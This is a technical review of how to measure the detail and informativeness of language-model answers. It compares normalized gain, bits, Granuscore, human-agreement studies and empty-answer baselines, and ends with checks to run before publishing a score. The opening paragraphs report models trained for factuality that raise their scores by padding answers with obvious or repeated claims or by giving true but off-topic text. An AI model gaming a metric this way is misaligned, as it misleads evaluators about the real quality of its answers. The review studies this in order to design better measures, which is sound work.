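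A model can raise its share of supported claims by repeating itself or stating the obvious. In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained Mistral-7B to pad its biographies with obvious statements, and that share rose from 54% to 83%. A version trained to repeat itself reached 78%. Their correction keeps only claims that don't imply one another and weights each by how surprising it would be to someone who knows only trivial facts, such as that the subject is a person. With this correction, the ordinary biographies scored 50%, the padded ones 36% and the repetitive ones 22%.

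True claims can also be off the subject. Amatya and colleagues asked a model trained to be factual for a biography of Diego Suarez, a garden designer. It replied that it had no information about him, then explained what garden designers do and named some famous designers. In the training reward, this answer scored 0.93 out of 1 for factuality and 0 for relevance. The relevance term could add at most 0.1 to the reward, so it would have done little to discourage such answers.

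For models that wrote long answers, counting only relevant claims as correct lowered the share of correct claims by 4 to 7 percentage points on biographies and by 11 to 15 on more varied questions. Those figures are upper limits, because human checkers agreed with the relevance filter on only 55% of the claims it removed. Selective Abstraction has no such filter. Its coverage measure compares a text only with its own first draft, so claims in the draft that are true but irrelevant count as information worth keeping. For the same reason, coverage can't be used to rank models. A model that keeps all of a sparse biography scores higher than one that keeps half of a detailed one.

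Claims also depend on each other for their meaning. Goren and colleagues examined ten biographies with 619 claims and found 114 cases in which one claim needed another for context. In 15 of these cases, editing at some threshold removed the supporting claim or made it less specific but left the dependent claim unchanged. The dependent claim became unclear in only four of those 15. Biographies therefore seem to stay mostly clear when edited claim by claim.

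Steps in mathematical reasoning often depend on earlier ones, so removing one claim can leave a later claim without support. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a filter removes one formula for a line's slope but keeps the next step, which sets "these" two formulas equal. The paper requires each claim to follow from the question, known facts and earlier claims, and its method takes those links into account when removing claims. On competition problems, the method reached 90% correctness by this standard while keeping at least 80% of the claims. The standard doesn't measure relevance, so a sound argument that doesn't address the question would pass.

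## Comparing detail across different kinds of question

Detail is hard to compare between answers from different answer ladders. Ellinger and colleagues illustrate this with "skateboarder" and "California", which both describe Tony Hawk. One ladder runs from "Tony Hawk" through "American skateboarder" and "skateboarder" to "sportsman". The other runs from "San Diego" through "California" and "United States" to "America". "San Diego" is finer than "California" because being born in San Diego implies being born in California. Being a skateboarder doesn't imply being born in California, or the reverse, so implication can't show whether "skateboarder" is finer or coarser than "California".

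In an average over mixed questions, a gain on one type can make up for a loss on another, so the evaluator has to decide how much detail on each type is worth. This is unnecessary if every question asks for a birth date. Suppose a test has equal numbers of date and place questions, and two models answer them all correctly. Model A gives years and cities, while model B gives full dates and countries. Model B is more informative about dates and model A about places. To rank them, the evaluator has to decide whether the step from a year to a full date is worth more than the step from a country to a city. If one model were more informative on both types, it would rank higher under any weighting.

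### How the reference set changes the order

Ellinger and Groh's normalized gain puts different kinds of question on one scale, but their ranking can depend on the prior, the range of answers assumed possible beforehand. The measure gives a year 0.539 and a country 0.505, so the year is slightly more informative. The year's score assumes a prior of 1,000 years. If the test covers only people born in one known century, a prior of 100 years is more suitable, and the year's gain becomes log 100 / log 36,500 = 0.438, which is below the country's. The order switches at a prior of about 400 years.

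The table applies both priors to the two models. The last two columns give bits without normalization.

| Answer | Gain, 1,000-year prior | Gain, 100-year prior | Bits, 1,000-year prior | Bits, 100-year prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.539 | 0.438 | 9.97 | 6.64 |
| Day | 1.000 | 1.000 | 18.48 | 15.16 |
| Country | 0.505 | 0.505 | 5.09 | 5.09 |
| City | 1.000 | 1.000 | 10.09 | 10.09 |
| Model A's average (years and cities) | 0.770 | 0.719 | 10.03 | 8.37 |
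| Model B's average (days and countries) | 0.752 | 0.752 | 11.79 | 10.12 |

Model A has the higher normalized gain with the longer prior, and model B has the higher one with the shorter prior, although neither model's answers have changed. The place scores depend on their reference set in the same way. If the list of cities were ten times as long, with the same share in each country, a country's normalized gain would fall from 0.505 to 0.380.

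The prior can also affect comparisons between training settings. Ellinger and Groh fixed their agreement threshold at 80% before comparing it with alternatives. Averaged over dates and places, the 80% threshold scored only 0.6 points higher on utility than the 90% threshold, on a 100-point scale. A prior spanning more years would raise the gain for years and decades but leave full dates at 1. This would favor the 90% threshold, which selects coarser dates, and might have put it ahead on utility. The 80% threshold would still have covered more questions.

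Any ranking of "skateboarder" and "California" by detail depends on an assumption about what was likely beforehand, and a better formula would not remove that dependence. In *Comparing Questions and Answers*, van Rooij (2009) points out that if one statement carries at least as many bits as another under every assignment of probabilities, it implies the other. "Skateboarder" and "California" don't imply each other, so some assignments make "skateboarder" the finer answer and others make "California" finer.

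### What bits fix and what they leave

With raw bits, model B leads by 1.76 bits under either prior. Going from a year to a day always divides the possibilities by 365, which adds 8.51 bits however many years were possible at the start. Going from a country to a city adds 5.00 bits. The prior adds the same amount to both models' scores, so it doesn't affect the difference between them.

The difference between the priors cancels only if both models answer correctly. If model A answered "I don't know" to the date questions, it would score zero on them, and model B's lead on each date would be 18.48 bits with one prior and 15.16 with the other. The prior can also change which of two single answers carries more bits. If only 34 years were possible, a year would carry about 5.09 bits, the same as a country. With fewer possible years, it would carry less than a country.

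Scoring in bits also gives some question types much more weight than others. A perfect date earns almost twice as much as a perfect city, so date questions have more influence on the average. A yes-or-no question with two equally likely answers can earn at most one bit, so it barely affects the average. With normalization, by contrast, a correct "yes" earns a full point, as much as an exact birth date.

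Measuring different facts against the same set is one way to avoid separate priors. Goren and colleagues count how many entities of the same type fit a claim, and present this as a way to compare claims that are not coarser or finer versions of each other. For example, "is a skateboarder" and "was born in California" both describe people, so the claim that fits fewer people is more informative. Wikidata probably lists fewer skateboarders than people born in California, which would make "is a skateboarder" the more informative claim.

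Scores are comparable only between claims about the same type of entity, so a biography and a description of a city are scored on different scales. Each score is divided by the starting uncertainty for that type. For people this is 23.56 bits, so a claim that halves the possibilities earns 0.04. For a type with only 1,092 members, the same halving would earn 0.10.

Answers that carry the same number of bits may also differ in usefulness. Van Rooij defines an answer's usefulness as the expected payoff of the best action given that answer, minus the expected payoff of the originally planned action given the same answer. Suppose a genealogist can request a birth record from either a French or a Belgian archive, and thinks it 60% likely that the person was born in France. Choosing the right archive is worth 1 point and the wrong one nothing, so the genealogist plans to write to the French archive.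 The answer "Belgium" is worth 1 point because it changes that plan. "France" carries 0.74 bits but is worth nothing, because the plan stays the same. The person's birth year might carry ten bits, but it is also worth nothing if it doesn't help to tell the two countries apart.

Van Rooij's measure suits an evaluator testing a model for one known task. Users of a general question-answering system make too many different decisions for anyone to list the payoffs.

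### What ranks compare

Rank weights don't need a reference set, but they depend on how the ladders were built. For example, "England" appears 487 times in GRANOLA-EQ, twice as the finest answer and 198 times as the coarsest.

By rank, "California" is finer than "skateboarder", because it is second on its ladder and "skateboarder" is third. Small changes to the ladders would reverse this order. Suppose the place ladder were San Diego, San Diego County, California, United States, and the person ladder were Tony Hawk, skateboarder, sportsman. With both ladders rescaled to run from 1 to 4, "skateboarder" would be finer, at 2.5 compared with 3 for "California".

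### How Granuscore works

Ellinger and colleagues built Granuscore to put any word or phrase on one scale without looking it up in a ladder. It works in six steps:

1. A language model called a hierarchy transformer turns the phrase into a point inside a ball. Its developers trained it on WordNet, a database that links English nouns to broader terms, so that general terms lie near the center and specific ones near the edge. The ball uses hyperbolic geometry, in which space expands rapidly toward the edge, as the number of branches does in a tree.
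2. The program measures the point's distance from the center. A greater distance suggests a finer term.
3. It compares the point with 999 fixed anchor terms, drawn at random from a sample of 50,000 Wikidata entries, and records how similar and how distant each one is.
4. A trained scorer combines these measurements. It consists of many decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones. Ellinger and colleagues trained it on 6,702 GRANOLA-EQ questions to predict an answer's position on a ladder rescaled to run from 1 to 4.
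5. The program converts the result to a percentile among about 119,000 WordNet nouns. A phrase that scores 40 is coarser than about 40% of those nouns, so lower scores mean finer terms.
6. For a sentence, it scores each noun phrase or other meaningful unit separately and takes the average. For a longer text, it averages the lowest 80% of the sentence scores, which limits the effect of unusually vague sentences.

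The number of anchors has little effect on accuracy across ladders, which was 83.37% with 33 anchors and 83.76% with 999. Accuracy rose and fell without a clear trend for numbers of anchors in between.

"Tony Hawk was born in California" scores 40.34. Replacing "California" with "the United States" raises the score to 54.77, and then replacing "Tony Hawk" with "a skateboarder" raises it to 74.53. On this scale, removing the name loses more detail than replacing the state with the country. The score also averages in words that don't answer the question. If the question is where Hawk was born, "California" and "Tony Hawk was born in California" give the same information, but the name affects the full sentence's score.

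### How well it orders answers

Ellinger and colleagues tested Granuscore on 1,220 GRANOLA-EQ questions whose answers had not appeared in training. It correctly ordered 89.03% of answer pairs from the same ladder and 83.76% of pairs drawn from the whole test set, nearly all of which combine answers from unrelated ladders. The last column shows how often each method put an entire ladder in order.

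| Method | Same ladder | Across ladders | Entire ladder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word count | 51.54% | 50.49% | 28.80% |
| Depth in WordNet | 67.32% | 58.12% | 60.39% |
| Anchors with an ordinary text encoder | 71.15% | 67.45% | 49.15% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 81.58% | 76.76% | 58.21% |
| Distance from the center alone | 87.86% | 80.82% | 73.50% |
| Granuscore | 89.03% | 83.76% | 74.36% |

Looking terms up in WordNet gave a level for only 17.61% of the answers. The hierarchy transformer can place phrases that WordNet doesn't contain. Using a phrase's distance from the center works almost as well as the full method, without any training on GRANOLA-EQ. GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, rated each answer separately on a four-point scale. It often gave several answers on one ladder the same rating, and the test counts ties as errors. Asking it to compare two answers directly might have worked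 better.

For unrelated ladders, the test takes the "right" order from the rescaled ranks. With Tony Hawk's two ladders, it would count "California" as finer than "skateboarder" only because of their positions. The 83.76% accuracy on these comparisons therefore shows that Granuscore can predict GRANOLA-EQ's ranks, but it doesn't show that those ranks are comparable. Granuscore also gives a term the same score whatever the question, so it can't match all the ranks in a dataset that places "England" at several levels.

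Ellinger and colleagues also compared sections of 978 scientific papers, expecting introductions to use coarser terms than reviews of related work. Granuscore's results matched this expectation in 68.71% of the papers. This was the best result from 63 ways of combining the sentence scores, all tried on the same papers, so the test is not independent evidence for the method they selected. Averaging all the sentence scores gave 67.48%, so the choice of method made little difference.

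### What it shows about four question sets

A shared scale makes it possible to compare whole tests. Ellinger and colleagues applied Granuscore to 16,689 questions from four sets: FACTS Parametric and SimpleQA, which ask for short facts; SQuAD, whose questions come from Wikipedia passages; and TruthfulQA. They collected answers of up to five sentences from models including Qwen3 and DeepSeek V3.2, and used GPT-4.1 nano to grade them. The table gives the average scores by outcome, with the difference between the first two rows in the last row.

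| Text scored | Correct | Wrong | Not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 70.1 | 65.4 | 67.2 |
| Reference answer | 59.4 | 45.8 | 48.7 |
| Model's answer | 69.6 | 66.0 | 72.5 |
| Gap between answer and reference | 10.2 | 20.2 | 23.8 |

The gap is about twice as large for wrong answers as for correct ones, but it predicts failure only moderately (AUROC 0.62, compared with 0.5 for guessing).

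A large gap between the reference's score and the model's seems to come mostly from the question, rather than from the model answering too vaguely. On average, the reference's score is 13.6 points lower for wrong answers than for correct ones, while the model's is only 3.6 points lower. Models fail more often when the reference is very detailed, so Ellinger and colleagues suggest using Granuscore to estimate how difficult a question is.

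They also conclude that models tend to keep to the level of detail implied by the question rather than adjust it to their confidence. Questions and answers do have similar scores, 70.1 and 69.6 when the answer is correct and 65.4 and 66.0 when it is wrong. But an answer in full sentences usually repeats names from the question, which would make the scores closer even if the model did adjust its detail. The gap has a similar weakness, because it compares an answer of several sentences with a reference that is often only two or three words long.

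Differences between the sets could explain part of the result too. Average accuracy was 5% on FACTS Parametric, 8% on SimpleQA, 30% on SQuAD and 43% on TruthfulQA, and the sets with finer references were harder. Pooling them would link finer references to wrong answers even if no single set showed that link. The researchers found no equally consistent pattern for answer length, question length or sentence structure, but four sets are too few to rule out other causes. Comparing answers only within each set would help, much as Ellinger and Groh's regression compared them only within each relation.

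### Choosing a way to compare types

The evaluator has five main options, and each relies on a different assumption.

| Option | What it assumes | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Compare only within a type | Questions of one type share a scale | No overall score |
| Normalize by type | The finest answer is worth the same for every type | Scores depend on the reference set |
| Use bits | One bit is worth the same everywhere | Types with many possibilities dominate |
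| Use a learned scale | Training ladders are comparable, and a term is equally fine in every question | Inherits the ladders' inconsistencies |
| Ask a judge | People or models share an idea of detail that spans types | Some answers can't be ordered |

A learned scale needs no list of possibilities, so it can score almost any text. Ellinger and colleagues warn that Granuscore may work poorly in fields that WordNet covers badly. In Ellinger and Groh's later study, Granuscore's agreement with human judgments was only fair.

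A judge can take the question into account, whereas Granuscore ignores it. Yet even for answers to the same question, Ellinger and Groh's two annotators decided that 21 of 200 pairs could not be ordered. Answers to different questions would probably be harder to order. The instructions for the annotators and for GPT-6 Luna explain "finer" with two examples, a city compared with a country and an exact date compared with a year. Each example compares two places or two times, so neither shows a judge how to compare a date with a place. An evaluator who wants such comparisons would have to specify what makes an answer finer, such as ruling out more possibilities or being more useful for a stated purpose.

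Comparing answers only within a question type makes the weakest assumption and is the safest default. An evaluator who needs a single number can add one afterwards, state the weights and prior used, and check whether the conclusion holds under other choices. In Ellinger and Groh's scores, fine-tuning raised Qwen3.5-9B's utility on both dates and places, so the overall effect is positive however the two types are weighted. For Gemma 4 31B, it raised utility by 18.1 points on dates and lowered it by 2.7 on places, so the overall effect is positive unless a place question counts nearly seven times as much as a date question. Reporting the scores by type lets readers judge whether that weighting would be reasonable, which they could not do from the average alone.

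### Questions without a natural ladder

Many questions don't ask for a date, a place or a named thing. *QuALITY* (2021), a test of reading comprehension on long texts, sorted its questions by question word. "Why" questions made up 24.6% and "how" questions 11.9%, not counting those that ask for a measurement. "Where" questions made up 1.3% and "when" questions 1.0%. The date and place scores would therefore apply directly to only a small part of this test, although some of the "what" questions (42.2%) may also ask for a date or place. A reading test doesn't represent what people ask in general.

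*Granularity & Uncertainty in LLM Responses* lists aligning granularity across "wildly different question types" among its research aims. The difficulties differ by question type.

A yes-or-no question has no level of detail between a full answer and no answer. If the two answers are equally likely, each carries one bit; otherwise, the less likely one carries more. In van Rooij's example, a biased coin lands heads three times in four, so "heads" carries 0.415 bits and "tails" carries 2. The average is 0.811 bits, less than for a fair coin. An unsure model can't give a less detailed version of "no", but it can say "most probably not". Van Rooij notes that such a reply is clearly relevant even though it rules out neither possibility. An evaluator should therefore check whether the answer's wording matches the model's confidence.

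People also tend to ask yes-or-no questions when they want more complex information than a date. *BoolQ* (2019), a collection of naturally occurring yes-or-no questions, found few like "Was Obama born in 1962?", because people usually ask when he was born. A reader may therefore need the reasons or exceptions behind a "yes", but a score of one bit or one point leaves these out.

An evaluator can score answers to list questions in bits if the candidates are known. Suppose the question is which of John, Mary and Sue are sick, and all eight combinations are equally likely. "John is sick" leaves four combinations and carries 1 bit, "Mary or Sue is sick" leaves six and carries 0.415 bits, and a complete answer carries 3 bits. The score also depends on how the evaluator reads the answer. "John" carries 1 bit if it means that at least John is sick, and 3 bits if it means that only John is sick,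 but the second reading is false if Mary is sick too. InFact's ladders give credit for every correct item, which fits the "at least" reading. For an open list, such as every newspaper a company has owned, there may be no agreed set of candidates, so the evaluator can instead report what share of the correct items the model named and what share of its items were correct.

Causal questions often have several correct answers that aren't coarser or finer versions of one another. Someone might explain a bridge collapse by saying that a cable snapped, that the cable had corroded or that the owner had neglected maintenance. Any one cause can be stated more coarsely, as when "a steel cable snapped" becomes "a part failed", but that doesn't settle which cause the reader wanted. *TellMeWhy* (2021), a set of "why" questions about short stories, asked people to judge whether an answer was grammatical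 and whether it could be inferred from the story. Under its instructions, an answer is invalid if it states something irrelevant instead of a plausible reason. It didn't ask people to judge the level of detail, so "a part failed" could pass as easily as a full explanation.

The usefulness of a how-to answer depends on whether the reader can follow it. "Change the server's settings and restart it" may correctly summarize a ten-step repair but be useless to someone who doesn't know which settings to change. An answer that gives nine of the ten steps may be no better if the missing step is essential, yet adding up the information in each step would give it nine-tenths of the credit. A better test is to have someone with a stated level of experience follow the instructions and to record whether they succeed. This measures how useful the answer is to that person, and an expert might do better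 with the one-line summary.

An evaluator can sometimes split a causal or how-to answer into atomic claims and count the entities that fit each one. But Goren and colleagues limit their measure to factual text and say that summaries and medical or legal answers need their own definitions of risk and coverage.

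## Checking a measure against human judgment and empty answers

A formula can be consistent and still not measure what people mean by an informative answer. One way to check this is to have people pick the more informative of two answers, over many pairs, and count how often the measure ranks the pair the same way. Another is to check that the measure gives low scores to answers that are true but empty, such as "an author" when the question asks who wrote a book. Errors in the reference answers and in the scoring program need separate checks.

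### Two annotators and 200 pairs of answers

Ellinger and Groh compared answers from their four models before and after fine-tuning. They chose 50 pairs of answers per model, split almost evenly among GRANOLA-EQ, SimpleQA and TruthfulQA, and used only the first sentence of each answer. Two annotators, working separately and without knowing which model wrote which answer, judged which answer in each pair was finer-grained. They had to ignore errors and length, and could also mark a pair as equally fine-grained, not comparable or containing an abstention.

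The annotators agreed on 68% of the pairs. Two people who label at random will also agree sometimes, so researchers usually report Cohen's kappa, written κ, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement depends on how often each person uses each label. If two people each mark half the pairs as equal, they will both do so on a quarter of the pairs by chance. A κ of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and a κ of 1 means it is perfect. The annotators' κ was 0.55, which implies a chance agreement of about 29%. Their actual agreement was 39 percentage points above chance, out of a possible 71. Researchers conventionally call a κ of this size moderate agreement.

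The annotators then discussed their disagreements and settled on final labels. The fine-tuned answer was coarser in 65 pairs, equally fine in 80 and finer in 17. Another 17 pairs contained an abstention. The annotators could not order the remaining 21, so there is no right order for a measure to recover in those pairs.

The table compares four methods with the final labels on the 162 pairs that the annotators could order. The top row, calculated from the label counts, gives the result for a rule that labels every pair as equal.

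| Method | Pairs matched | Agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "equal" | 80 | 49% | 0 |
| Granuscore | 94 | 58% | 0.26 |
| Word count | 104 | 64% | 0.38 |
| Granuscore and word count | 113 | 70% | 0.48 |
| GPT-6 Luna as judge | 122 | 75% | 0.57 |

Granuscore, which estimates how specific a phrase is from its position in a learned hierarchy, matched human judgments on only 14 more pairs than the rule that labels every pair "equal". In an earlier test on GRANOLA-EQ's ladders, it ordered 89% of pairs correctly, while word count was close to chance. Ellinger and colleagues listed that test's lack of a direct comparison with human judgments as a limitation.

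The two tests differ in ways that could explain the reversal. The ladder test leaves out ties, but about half of the pairs in the human study are ties. The ladder test also mostly compares short phrases, while the annotators compared whole sentences, where Granuscore's average includes words that don't answer the question. This sample may also have favored word count. Fine-tuned answers tend to be shorter, and here they were coarser far more often than finer, so guessing that the shorter answer was coarser worked well. That guess might work less well for answers from two unrelated models.

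The combined measure has the same weakness because it gives word count a weight of 0.7 and Granuscore a weight of 0.3. It divides each difference by its standard deviation and adds the weighted results. Two answers count as equally fine if the total is within 0.393 of zero. Changing "Tony Hawk was born in California" to "Tony Hawk was born in the United States" raises Granuscore by 14.43 points, which adds 0.38 to the total, but the new sentence is two words longer, which subtracts 0.19. The total is therefore 0.19, and the two sentences count as equally fine even though one names a state and the other a country. If Granuscore stays the same, cutting five words is enough for an answer to count as coarser.

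Ellinger and Groh cross-validated the first three measures, testing each on pairs they had not used to set its weights and cutoffs. When they fitted the combination to all 162 pairs and tested it on the same pairs, κ rose from 0.48 to 0.53, so reporting the second figure would overstate the agreement.

GPT-6 Luna did best, but it matched only nine more pairs than the combination. With 162 pairs, each κ has a margin of error of roughly 0.12, so the difference may be due to chance. On all 200 pairs, the judge's κ was 0.62, compared with 0.55 between the annotators. This doesn't show that it judges better than a person, because it was compared with labels that two people had agreed on after discussion, which are probably more reliable than either person's first attempt.

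### When "an author" wins

To decide which of two answers is better, Ellinger and Groh used a rule that considers correctness before fineness. A correct answer beats an abstention, which beats a wrong answer. If both answers are correct, the finer one wins. They call the result a preference, but it comes from this rule, not from asking readers to choose.

They tested the rule by comparing every model with a fixed, empty answer for each type of question. The empty answers were that a book "was written by an author", a person "was married to someone", a building "is owned by an entity" and a musician "is represented by a record label". They counted these answers as always correct. The table gives the results on GRANOLA-EQ before and after fine-tuning.

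| Model | Correct answers | Correct and finer than the empty answer | Empty answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-1.2B | 6.8% → 38.3% | 6.8% → 33.0% | 93.2% → 61.9% |
| Ministral 3 3B | 11.6% → 36.3% | 11.5% → 34.4% | 88.4% → 63.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 20.3% → 52.8% | 20.3% → 32.8% | 79.7% → 48.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 25.4% → 36.2% | 25.2% → 31.8% | 74.6% → 63.9% |

The empty answer won more often than it lost against each of the eight versions. It beats a model whenever the model is wrong or abstains, so a model has to be right more than half the time to win more often than it loses, however informative its correct answers are.

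This result reflects the rule more than the models. The rule counts wins without measuring how much information each adds, so naming the right author counts no more than avoiding an error by answering "an author". It also ranks "an author" above "I don't know", although neither helps a reader who wants a name. Abstentions account for about two-thirds of the original Gemma's losses.

A score with an explicit error penalty can reverse the result. Suppose a model names the right author 40% of the time and a wrong one 60% of the time. Under the rule, it loses to the empty answer "an author" by 60 to 40. If a correct name scores 1, an empty answer 0 and a wrong name −0.5, the model averages 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 and beats the empty answer. If a wrong name scores −1, the model averages −0.2 and loses to it. Whether the model is better than an empty answer therefore depends on the size of the error penalty,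 which the rule doesn't specify.

Empty answers are still useful for checking a gain in accuracy. Fine-tuning raised Qwen's accuracy by 32.5 points, but the share of its answers that were correct and finer than the empty answer rose by only 12.5 points. LFM's accuracy rose by a similar amount, 31.5 points, and its share of such answers rose by 26 points. After fine-tuning, about 19% of Qwen's answers tied with the empty answer, up from none.

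"I don't know" is another simple baseline. Under the same rule, only two of the eight versions beat it more often than they lost to it. The fine-tuned Qwen won 52.8% of the time and lost 44.2%, while the original Gemma won 25.4% and lost 23.7%.

### Errors in the references

Some answer ladders give credit for empty answers. Yona and colleagues checked a GRANOLA-EQ sample of 124 questions and 358 answers by hand. They found that 6% of the examples included a trivial answer and 9% had answers in the wrong order. When the question asks which music label represents Sarah Buxton, the ladder is "Lyric Street Records", then "a music label". With λ at 0.3, the second answer scores 0.74, although it only repeats the question.

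A model can lose points for adding detail if a ladder's answers are in the wrong order. The ladder for the owner of Eccles Coliseum is "Southern Utah University", "a public university", "a public university in Utah", so the third answer is more specific than the second. If the evaluator requires exact matches, adding "in Utah" to "a public university" lowers the score from 0.74 to 0.55.

References can also lack true details. Ellinger and Groh treat Wikidata's precision as the finest they can verify. If Wikidata gives only a birth year, a model that correctly states the full date scores −1, while one that states only the year scores 0.539. They haven't measured how often this happens, but the error always favors coarser answers.

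Missing answers affect ladders too. One annotator judged 136 GRANOLA-EQ answers from the human study, first using only the references. The annotator then looked up 12 of them on the web because their references seemed insufficient or misleading, and changed eight labels. Ellinger and Groh tested GPT-6 Luna as a judge of correctness on 96 of the answers. It agreed with the annotator on 89.6% of them before the lookups and 92.7% after, so some of its apparent errors were errors in the labels based only on the references.

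A correct coarse answer may also be a guess, such as "Russia" for the birthplace of someone with a Russian-sounding name. With an error penalty of 1, guessing a country raises the expected score if the guess is right more than 66% of the time, which may be the case for some names. An evaluator could test for this by asking about invented people with similar names. A model that answers "Russia" for them too is probably relying on the name.

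### Errors in matching and parsing

A similarity score could replace answer ladders only if it were higher for true coarse answers than for false ones. In Yona and colleagues' test, BLEURT barely met this requirement, averaging 0.28 for true coarse answers and 0.26 for false ones. For example, "London" is a true answer to the question of where Battersea Park is, but it scored 0.06 against the reference "Battersea". The low score is reasonable as a measure of similarity because the two names don't mean the same thing.

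Averages this close don't prove that the two groups overlap completely, and true coarse answers made up only 5.6% of the total. An evaluator who wants to use a similarity score should calculate how often it rates a true coarse answer above a false one. If it does so only about half the time, the score can't replace a ladder.

Parsing errors are harder to notice because they can affect one system more than another. Ellinger and Groh reviewed how their program had linked place names to Wikidata, using an AI coding agent to find likely errors and a person to check them. They made 417 corrections, which affected 442 saved answers. The fine-tuned models' test scores didn't change, but the baselines' scores improved. The fine-tuned version of Gemma had been ahead on places, but after the corrections the original leads by 19.2 to 16.5 in utility, on a scale where 100 is perfect.

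Fine-tuned answers may be easier to parse because they tend to be shorter and simpler. In a check of 20 questions, the program correctly handled 16 of the 20 original answers and all 12 fine-tuned answers that named a place. The other eight fine-tuned answers were abstentions. In two of its four errors, the program turned a correct city into a wrong answer, changing the score from 1 to −1. Over 20 answers, those two errors lower average utility by 0.2, or 20 points on the scale where Ministral gained 16.8 from fine-tuning on places. Twenty answers are too few for a reliable estimate.

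### Checking counts and fact-checks

Goren and colleagues compared Wikidata's entity counts with estimates by one person and by a web-searching agent that had not seen the counts. The table compares the resulting information scores, which normally run from 0 to 1.

| Comparison | Claims | Correlation | Average difference | Within 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikidata and agent | 500 | 0.75 | 0.135 | 51% |
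| Wikidata and person | 100 | 0.80 | 0.113 | 50% |
| Agent and person | 100 | 0.9998 | 0.003 | 100% |

The rank correlations (0.75 and 0.81 for the first two rows) are almost the same as the correlations between the raw scores, so a few extreme scores don't explain the agreement. However, the agent and the person may not have been independent.

All three comparisons check how accurate the counts are. They don't show whether people find a claim more informative when fewer entities fit it. To test that, researchers would have to show people pairs of claims, such as "was born in London" and "was a Mexican painter", and ask which tells them more.

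Goren and colleagues also checked the agent that marks claims as supported or unsupported by Wikipedia. They labeled 500 claims by hand and found 273 supported. The agent marked 90.5% of those 273 as supported, and 92.2% of all the claims it marked as supported were correct. It therefore wrongly accepted about 21 claims and wrongly rejected about 26. These errors nearly cancel out, so the agent marked 46% of the claims as unsupported, close to the 45% found by hand.

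The agent's errors wouldn't cancel out for a more accurate model. If only 5% of the model's claims were unsupported and the agent's error rates stayed the same, the agent would label about 14% as unsupported. Most of these would be supported claims that the agent had failed to verify. An evaluator should therefore check the fact-checker on text about as accurate as the text it will score.

### Whether coarser texts are more useful

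Readers may not prefer an edited text even when it has lower risk and high coverage, so Goren and colleagues compared 100 original texts with versions edited by Selective Abstraction, which replaces doubtful claims with coarser ones. GPT-5.6 Sol judged each pair three times without being told which text was edited. The instructions were to judge from the asker's perspective, weigh correctness against relevant information, and not favor a text for its length. The model could consult up to two web sources per pair. The table gives the majority verdicts.

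| Model that wrote the text | Coarsened text preferred | Tie | Original preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3 | 5 | 12 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 15 | 4 | 1 |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 12 | 3 | 5 |
| Qwen3-4B Thinking | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| Total | 58 | 21 | 21 |

The judge preferred the coarsened text overall, but not for GPT-5.2. For the four open models, it preferred the coarsened text 55 times and the original 9 times, while for GPT-5.2 it preferred the original 12 times and the coarsened text 3 times. In many of the pairs where GPT-5.2's original won, the two texts were similarly correct, so coarsening had removed detail without clearly improving accuracy. When the coarsened text won, coarsening had removed an important error and kept the core of the answer.

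GPT-5.2 was also the model for which Selective Abstraction had its largest advantage over deleting doubtful claims, with a 36% smaller area under the risk-coverage curve on biographies. The two results are compatible because coarsening claims can be much better than deleting them and still be worse than leaving a fairly accurate text alone. Newer models that make fewer errors may give results closer to GPT-5.2's than to the overall total.

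This is mostly evidence about a model's preferences. One person judged 30 of the pairs and agreed with the majority verdict on 25. The person's agreement with each of the three rounds of judging ranged from κ = 0.49 to 0.67. Goren and colleagues don't report which texts the person preferred for each model, so the GPT-5.2 exception has no separate human check.

### Checks to run before publishing a score

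1. Have at least two people compare answers from the systems under test, and let them mark pairs as not comparable. Report κ and the number of pairs they could not order.
2. Compare the measure with word count and with a rule that always gives the most common label. Test any fitted weights on new pairs.
3. Score "an author", "I don't know" and the best fixed level of detail with the same program as the models.
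4. Read a sample of the answer ladders for trivial and misordered entries.
5. Look up a sample of the answers marked wrong, especially those with more detail than the reference.
6. Check the parser on each system's answers separately, with the systems' names hidden, then rescore everything after corrections.
7. Ask about invented people to see how many coarse answers are guesses.
8. Ask the intended readers which answers they find more useful, and report the results for each model.
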